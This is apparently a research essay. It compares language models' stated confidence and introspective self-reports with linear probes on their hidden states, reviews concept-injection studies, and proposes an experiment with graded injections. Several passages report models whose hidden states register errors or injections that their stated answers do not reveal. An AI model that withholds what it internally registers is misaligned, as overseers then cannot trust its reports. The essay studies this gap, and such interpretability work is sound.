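With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe is wrong only on C, and the report is wrong on both C and D, so the report corrects none of the probe's errors. But the probe scores C above B, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. Adding the report's score to the probe's ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones and raises the AUROC to 1.

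Combining stated confidence with a probe can also fail to improve on the probe even when stated confidence is often right where the probe is wrong, because the combination needs a reliable rule for choosing between them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this problem when they combined people's judgments with those of language models. On 12.7% of 3,957 items, a committee of people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Choosing the right judge every time would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Yet across 260 set-ups with Sonnet or Gemini, the best tested rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better judge alone.

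### Low correlation in small Qwen models

In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues compared stated confidence with probes on the same items, and Ghosh and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to five Qwen2.5 models. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's score was only 0.086.

This is partly because the three ways of asking for confidence described earlier correlated with each other at 0.25 at best. Under the usual correction for measurement noise, a measure that correlates at 0.25 with another version of itself can correlate with anything else at about 0.5 at most. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.086, unless Ghosh and colleagues' wording was even less reliable.

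When they calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and task, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this correlation to differences in difficulty between the combinations. For example, if a model gets 60% of arithmetic questions right and 10% of questions about obscure facts, calibration pulls both scores towards 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.1 for the facts. The scores are then correlated across the full set, even if they are unrelated within each task.

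Ghosh and colleagues had stated confidence, a probe score and ten sampled answers for each of 842 questions. They measured each signal's resolution, which is how much accuracy varies between answers with different confidence scores. A model that always states the same confidence has a resolution of zero. The resolution was 0.032 for stated confidence and 0.052 for the probe. Since 28% of the answers were correct, a perfect signal would have scored 0.202.

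These figures show that the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but not whether adding stated confidence would improve on the probe alone. Some of the resolution of both signals may come from differences in difficulty between tasks, because calibration builds those differences into the scores.

Exceptions would also be hard to interpret here, because this probe predicts consistency rather than correctness. If a model repeats the same wrong answer ten times, the probe should give that answer a high score. A verbal report that expressed doubt would correct this error, but a probe trained on correctness might not have made the error at all.

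The paper also sorts the 842 questions into four groups, by whether stated confidence is high or low and whether agreement among sampled answers is high or low. This sorting doesn't use the probe, so it doesn't show how the probe and the report disagree. The groups also depend heavily on the cut-off between high and low. Calibrated stated confidence exceeded 0.5 in only one of the ten combinations. With 0.5 as the cut-off, 86 questions had low stated confidence and high agreement, and only nine had high stated confidence and low agreement.

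At that cut-off, the number of exceptions would depend mainly on how the probe's errors divide between correct and wrong answers, as it does for a model that always answers Yes. A better analysis would match the cut-offs and retrain the probe on correctness. Ghosh and colleagues have published their code and the models' answers, so other researchers could run it.

### What output signals add to a probe

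Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, came closer to the necessary test by combining a probe with several signals from the model's output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one of which was multiple choice. In the other, a recall task, the model read about an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. They counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for a different weakness counted as correct.

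For each task, they trained one classifier on each of five types of output information, including the answer's text, the prompt and the model's token probabilities. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then measured how much this classifier's predictions improved when it also received a probe's score.

That comparison shows what the probe adds to the output signals. The paper also reports the probe's own AUROC, so we can calculate what the output signals add to the probe.

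| Model and task | Output signals | Probe | Both | Gain over output signals | Gain over probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0467 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0195 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0604 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0145 |

The combination beats the probe in all four cases. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the probe puts about 17% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, compared with 15% for the combination, so the combination corrects at least two of every 17 pairs the probe misorders. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the gains over the probe. It also doesn't test verdicts at a fixed cut-off, so we can't convert these pairs into a number of exceptions.

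Stated confidence probably contributes little to the combination's performance. Li and colleagues didn't include it among the output signals for multiple choice. For recall, they included it in a group of 14 features that also covered token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers. Removing the whole group lowered the combination's AUROC only from 0.9905 to 0.9891 for Qwen and from 0.9752 to 0.9725 for Llama.

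Most of the improvement over the recall probe seems to come from the answer's text. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers in the answer alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have memorized which ones were fake. Stated confidence might have corrected some of the same errors without the text, but the published results don't include that test.

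The gain from adding output signals also depends on how good the probe is. In one variation on Qwen's recall task, Li and colleagues wrote a separate statement for each catalogue number, saying that it exists, and trained the probe on those statements. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, and the gain from adding output signals shrank from 0.047 to 0.015. Some of the errors that the output signals seemed to correct may therefore have been due to a weak probe. However, about 93% of the test statements also appeared in the training data, so memorization may also have contributed to the probe's improvement.

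On multiple-choice questions, removing token probabilities and agreement among samples made the combination slightly worse than the probe alone. Its AUROC was 0.825 for Qwen and 0.782 for Llama, compared with 0.829 and 0.792 for their probes. Adding weak signals can therefore slightly lower AUROC, which is another reason a lack of improvement wouldn't establish nesting.

### Equal rankings of forecasts

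*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. The model reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76.

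The probe and stated confidence could both have an AUROC of 0.76 because they rank the items in nearly the same way, or because each identifies different errors. Combining the two scores would help show which, but the paper doesn't report a combination. If the scores were normally distributed and their errors were unrelated, their average would have an AUROC of about 0.84. If they gave the same ranking, the AUROC would stay at 0.76.

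The model's stated confidence and the probe differ more in which forecasts they accept than in how they rank them. When the model stated a probability of around 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time, while the probe's scores stayed close to the actual rates. A cut-off of 0.5 on stated confidence would therefore let through many wrong forecasts, and a higher cut-off would remove many of those errors.

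Another experiment suggests that the two scores respond to much of the same evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article from the prompt or added a fabricated one, then measured how each score changed. Across 1,792 cases, the probe predicted the direction of the change in the stated probability 84% of the time. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57.

If a misleading article raises both the probe's score and the model's stated confidence for a wrong forecast, both can be wrong about that forecast. But these probes use hidden states from the model's written reasoning, so they may partly detect a conclusion the model has already written down. The experiment also didn't test which changes made each score more accurate.

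The probe had a clearer advantage for two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI. Its AUROC was 0.768 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for stated confidence. In some cases, the reasoning that the probe read already contained a draft answer or a probability. Without these cases, the probe's advantage for GLM-4.5-Air was still clear, at 0.110. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

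*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* gives a similar comparison for five open models. After the models had answered, the best probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on maths and 0.15 on logic. For logic, this means that among pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the share misordered only by stated confidence is 15 percentage points larger than the share misordered only by the probe. The difference doesn't show how many pairs only the probe misorders, and those are the pairs where stated confidence could help.

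### Wrong solutions with high confidence

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report part of the overlap between a probe's verdicts and a model's confidence ratings. Qwen2.5-3B solved maths problems and rated its confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model rated its confidence 4 or 5 and the probe correctly flagged an error. Because the probe was right in these cases, they are not examples of stated confidence correcting it.

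The average rating was 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. A rating below 4 is at least two points short of the maximum, and correct solutions fell short by only 0.13 points on average, so at most 6.5% of them can have been rated below 4. If we treat 4 and 5 as "correct", the report was right on at least 93.5% of correct solutions. If the probe flagged a correct solution as wrong, the report didn't share that error unless the solution was one of the few rated below 4.

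By the same calculation, at most 22.5% of wrong solutions had a rating below 4, so the report was wrong on at least 77.5%. Since the report was wrong and the probe right on 65%, both were wrong on at least 12.5%. This assumes that the average ratings and the 65% describe the same set of solutions.

Qwen2.5-3B's ratings thus resemble the earlier example of a model that always answers Yes. They can correct the probe's false alarms without containing any information the probe missed. If we trusted every high rating, we would also accept most of the wrong solutions that the probe caught.

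We can't calculate containment, because Yuan and colleagues don't say how many correct solutions the probe flagged. The probe's accuracy is also unclear, since its AUROC was 0.953 in a test on 200 problems but 0.800 in another analysis with 89 solutions. For 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the average error score was 0.28 for correct solutions and 0.48 for wrong ones, just below the probe's cut-off of 0.5.

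### Does training a report bring its errors closer to the probe's?

Researchers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the effect on the overlap between the report's errors and the probe's depends on what they train the model to state. The invented example below starts with the earlier probe, which makes 100 errors on 1,000 items, and a report that makes 250.

| Report | Report errors | Shared errors | Exceptions | Containment |
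|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 250 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| After training on whether answers are correct | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After training on the probe's scores | 110 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Training the report on either correctness or the probe's scores makes it more accurate. Training on correctness can lower containment because the report may stop making some of the errors it shared with the probe. Training on the probe's scores removes most of the errors that only the report made, but it also makes the report repeat more of the probe's errors. The number of shared errors rises from 70 to 95, so comparing the report with the probe reveals fewer of the probe's errors.

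This fits the earlier result in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where a model trained to state its probe's score missed the same kind of error that the probe missed.

Shi and colleagues observed something similar when people received help from Gemini. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the change, but it shows that a judge can become more accurate overall while correcting fewer of another judge's errors.

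There is less evidence about training on correctness. Sarfati and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after training with DCPO, a method that trains reasoning and stated confidence separately. On competition maths problems, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.929 after training. The AUROC of the best confidence score other than the probe's rose from 0.752 to 0.865, so the probe's lead shrank by more than half.

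In both models, however, that other score came from token probabilities. The researchers didn't ask the untrained model for its confidence, so we can't tell how much training improved its reports. Token probabilities were the best alternative to the probe, so the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.865. After the researchers adjusted its scale, the stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe but still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

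The forecasting results are also weak evidence that training can narrow the gap in ranking between stated confidence and probes. Eternis trained its model to forecast, and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers as well as its probe did. The two GLM models' stated confidence ranked answers less well than their probes did. But the models differ in many other ways, so training may not explain the difference.

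*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trains a separate predictor on hidden states from before the answer to imitate a probe that uses hidden states from after it. On factual questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the probe. This helps researchers estimate confidence before the model answers, but it doesn't change the confidence the model itself reports.

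A study comparing the overlap in errors before and after training would also have to account for changes in the model's answers and hidden states. If the trained model answers more questions correctly, the two versions' self-reports will be tested on different sets of wrong answers. To avoid this, researchers could ask both versions to judge the same answers from the original model, then count how many of the original probe's errors each version repeats. They should also train a new probe on the trained model, because the old one may not work on the changed hidden states.

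## Can the question be asked about a model's own internal states?

Researchers can look up whether the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878, but not whether a model is interested in a conversation. To find that out, they can ask the model or run a probe. They usually have nothing else to check either result against, so they often treat the probe's result as the truth.

Using either the probe or the report to define the truth settles the overlap question before anyone collects data. If the probe defines the truth, it can't be wrong, and every disagreement is a report error. Strict nesting then holds trivially because there are no exceptions, and containment is zero divided by zero. If the report defines the truth, every disagreement is an exception and containment is 0%. Nobody can assume what state a language model is in the way Williamson could assume that the woman in his example feels cold at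 dawn and not at noon.

### Ratings of happiness and interest

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' numeric self-ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was on a scale from 0 to 9. They left these questions and ratings out of the ongoing conversation.

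To build a probe, they told the model to adopt one of two opposite moods, such as sad or happy, while it answered neutral questions. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states in the two moods. They read the probe during the reply before the rating question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

The probe's score measured before the question had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 of 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, it explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings. When measured after the question, the score had a significant positive association in 19 combinations and explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in those 19.

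The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the score at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. So even if researchers treat the probe's score as the correct answer, that answer depends on when they read the score. A score read after the question is also less independent of the model's rating, because both come from the same computation.

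For wellbeing, interest and focus, the probe's average score fell over the conversation while the model's average self-rating rose. The self-ratings may be wrong, or, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, the probe may measure how happy the text sounds. We can't tell which without an independent measure of the model's internal states.

One of their checks on the probes nearly supplies that source. They told each model to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, or did the equivalent for another state, then deleted the instruction and ran the probe on the reply. The score was significantly higher for the happy reply than for the sad one, or for the equivalent pair, in 31 of 32 combinations. The instruction serves as the label, so the probe can be wrong. Researchers could also ask the model for a rating after each reply and score it against the same label. But the model could work out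 its rating from the cheerful text of its reply, as any reader could.

A better test would change the hidden state and leave the text alone. Martorell and Bianchi also did this, adding the probe's own direction to the hidden states, and the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. This shows that the direction can influence ratings, but it can't test the probe. If the probe's score is *h*·*v*, where *h* is the hidden state and *v* is a direction of length 1, adding α*v* to *h* always raises the score by exactly α. A test that the probe could fail would have to use a vector from another source.

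### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set the state by experiment in several versions of Claude, the model made by the company Anthropic. The method is called concept injection:

1. Record the hidden state just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector that represents bread.
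2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden states in one layer while the model reads the question and answers. On the other trials, add nothing.

Because the researcher injects the concept, the right answer is known on every trial. Lindsey counted a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the publicly released Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

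The success rate depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. It was highest about two-thirds of the way through the network and was similar at strengths 2 and 4. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting anything unusual. The model detected random vectors less readily than concept vectors. It detected them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

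These reports lean strongly towards No, so containment would depend mostly on how the probe's errors divide between the two classes (here, missed injections and false alarms), as it does with models that endorse nearly everything.

Very strong injections also made the model incoherent, so self-reports can become unreliable again at high strengths, even if the injection is then easier for a probe to detect. This conflicts with the margin argument's assumption that items get easier as they move away from the boundary.

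### Is the model detecting the injection?

A model can correctly report an injection without having any information specific to injections. In the original design, an injection is the only unusual event, so "my hidden states were altered" and "something is odd here" are true on the same trials.

Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its hidden states unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but both also often classified the obsession trials as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

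A probe trained only on injected and untouched trials might, like the self-report, learn to detect oddness. Both would then be wrong on the obsession trials, and a study without such trials would miss those errors.

The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) proposes a different explanation, based on tests of 14 open models. Injection tended to push the models' output margin between YES and NO towards zero, even for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". A strong initial NO therefore tended to weaken regardless of the question.

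An invented example shows how this could produce Lindsey's results. Suppose an injection shrinks every margin to a third of its size. A margin of −4.5 for "Did you detect an injected thought?" would rise to −1.5, raising the chance of a YES from 1% to 18%. For "Is the Earth flat?", a margin of −15 would rise to −5, but the chance of a YES would stay below 1%. Lindsey checked that injections didn't produce more YES answers to unrelated questions, but this check could miss a large change in the margin.

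The post's results are mixed. On average across the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the detection question towards YES by almost exactly as much as it shifted answers to the factual questions, but the detection shift was much larger in some models and much smaller in others. Shrinking the margin also can't raise the chance of a YES above 50%, so it can't fully explain why Gemma 3 27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

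A second test in the post compared trials where the concept in the question matched the injected concept with trials where it differed. No model output YES significantly more often when the two matched. This suggests that the models responded to the disturbance from the injection and not to the injected concept.

In a comment on the post, a researcher behind another study objected that the injection stayed on while the model answered, which adds noise and makes the model more likely to name the concept even if it hasn't detected the injection. That other study, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), injects concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, before the model replies. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible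 raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

If a probe missed some injections for reasons unrelated to the self-report's misses, the self-report would also miss 99.7% of those injections with the first prompt and about 60% with the second.

### When the probe and the model answer different questions

Researchers can also establish the ground truth by altering the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models two- to four-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number off by one. They trained probes to detect whether the context contained such an error.

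The best probe for each of the five model versions had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997, yet the four versions without extended reasoning expressed no doubt on any of the 258 problems examined for each. This is weak evidence about nesting, even though it looks like an extreme case of a model "knowing" about an error and not mentioning it.

The probes made too few errors to give a precise estimate of how often self-reports repeat them. If the probes' scores were normally distributed and half of the problems contained an error, these AUROCs would correspond to an accuracy of about 94% to 97%, or roughly 7 to 16 errors per probe on 258 problems. Even if a self-report repeated every one of those errors, the true share of probe errors it doesn't repeat could still be as high as 17% with 16 errors, or 35% with 7.

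The models were also never asked the probe's question, which was whether an earlier answer was wrong. They only had to solve the next step and, in one condition, state their confidence. Counting the missing answer as "no error" would record a No for every item, whatever the model could have said if asked.

Goel and colleagues' results show that a probe can do well on one question and fail on a closely related one. The probes that detected wrong context almost perfectly were at chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53, at predicting whether the error in the context would spoil the final answer. These AUROCs may be imprecise because few answers were spoiled. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without an inserted error, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

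A better version of the study would ask, "Is any earlier answer in this conversation wrong?" and use subtler errors, so that the probe fails more often. The inserted error would still be visible in the text, so the study would test how well the model checks its context more than how well it reports a hidden state.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) put the same question to models and to probes. The study altered hidden states in eight open models, for example by scaling them or adding noise, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. The models' answers were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara trained linear probes on two of the models, and the probes were right on 95.8% and 75.0% of held-out cases.

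The second probe makes many errors, but these reports contain little that could correct them. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes/no answer on every trial. Its stated confidence in that answer was more informative and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A study of overlap in this model should therefore use the confidence rating.

### A probe and a report on the same injections

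One way to avoid a bias towards Yes or No is to ask where the injection was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed models nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into the words of one, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model's answer and the probe's prediction concern the same question on the same trials, and the experimenter knows the correct answer, so this is the closest published study to one that would test whether their errors overlap.

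In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the results depended on the layer when the injected vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. Each setting had 1,080 trials, so the accuracies can be converted into approximate error counts.

| Injection layer | Probe accuracy | Report accuracy | Probe errors | Report errors | Containment if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 10 | 112 | 10% |
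| 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 183 | 673 | 62% |

The probe made 183 errors in the layer-6 setting, enough for a useful test. But Rubin and colleagues saved only overall accuracies for these trials, not individual verdicts, so the readouts could have shared anywhere from none to all of those errors.

A choice among nine sentences would also help explain any shared errors. If the report and the probe were both wrong for unrelated reasons, and their errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong sentences, those errors would match only one time in eight. They would usually match if the report were a degraded copy of the probe's signal. A yes/no question can't separate these cases because two wrong answers always match.

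The probe read the position where the model was about to answer, so it might partly have detected the answer. But that can't fully explain its accuracy, because early in training the probe was right about the layer-0 injections 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). Even before any training, when the weights were random, the probe reached 37.2%. A probe can therefore detect an injection even when the model hasn't learned to report it.

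### A proposed experiment with graded strengths

The following design is a proposal. Rubin and colleagues varied the strength of their injections from 0.25 to 4, but they didn't measure whether self-reports and probes erred on the same items, and their task has no boundary between two answers.

*Detecting the Disturbance* and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) both inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask the model which injection was stronger, a question that has a correct answer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* then swaps the strengths and asks again, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores 50%.

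If the strengths are α₁ and α₂, the truth depends on whether *x* = α₁ − α₂ is positive or negative. The size of *x* is the distance from the boundary, like the number of degrees above or below 10°C in the thermometer example. A study could work like this:

1. **Choose the strengths.** Keep their average at 2 and vary the difference from 0.25 to 4. This keeps the total strength of the two injections the same on easy and hard trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scales each injection to the length of the original hidden state and chooses the layer and strength on separate calibration data, which would also suit this design.
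2. **Inject only into the two sentences.** *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) already limits the injection to the target sentence in this kind of test. Leaving the question and reply untouched prevents the injection from acting directly on the model's answer.
3. **Read the probe just after the sentences.** A probe on the injected words could simply measure the vector that the researchers added.
4. **Train the probe on other concepts and sentences.** It must judge vectors that it has never seen.
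5. **Repeat each trial with several probes and wordings,** as in the earlier protocol.

Suppose the study runs 1,000 trials at each difference, with these invented results. The last column shows how many shared errors we would expect if the readouts were unrelated at each difference.

| Difference in strength | Probe errors | Report errors | Expected shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 | 450 | 135 |
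| 0.5 | 150 | 400 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 250 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 1,230 | 206 |

If "reliable" means wrong at most 5% of the time, the probe becomes reliable at a difference of 1 and the report at a difference of 4. The report is therefore unreliable at every difference where the probe is, as expected if their margins are nested.

Overall containment would be 41%, compared with 25% if the errors were unrelated across all 5,000 trials, and the difference in strength accounts for the whole excess. If the readouts were more closely connected, they would share more errors than expected among trials with the same difference in strength. For example, if they shared 240 errors instead of 135 at a difference of 0.25, containment there would be 80% instead of 45%, and distance from the boundary couldn't explain the increase.

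This design could also include obsession trials, in which researchers would add text about the concept next to the sentence with the weaker injection. If a readout then chose that sentence more often, it would be responding to how prominent the concept was and not only to the injection.

Difficulty will depend on the concept as well as the strength. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma never detected 63 of the 500 concepts, though it nearly always detected 55 others at the same layer and strength. It did well on vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms but failed on irony and karma. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", so the hard concepts may differ between models.

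Researchers should therefore measure, for each concept, how large the difference must be before each readout becomes reliable. The two zones could be nested on average but cross for some concepts. If Gemma reliably compared injections of garlic at a difference of 0.5, while probes trained on other concepts often got the same comparisons wrong, that would be evidence against nested zones.
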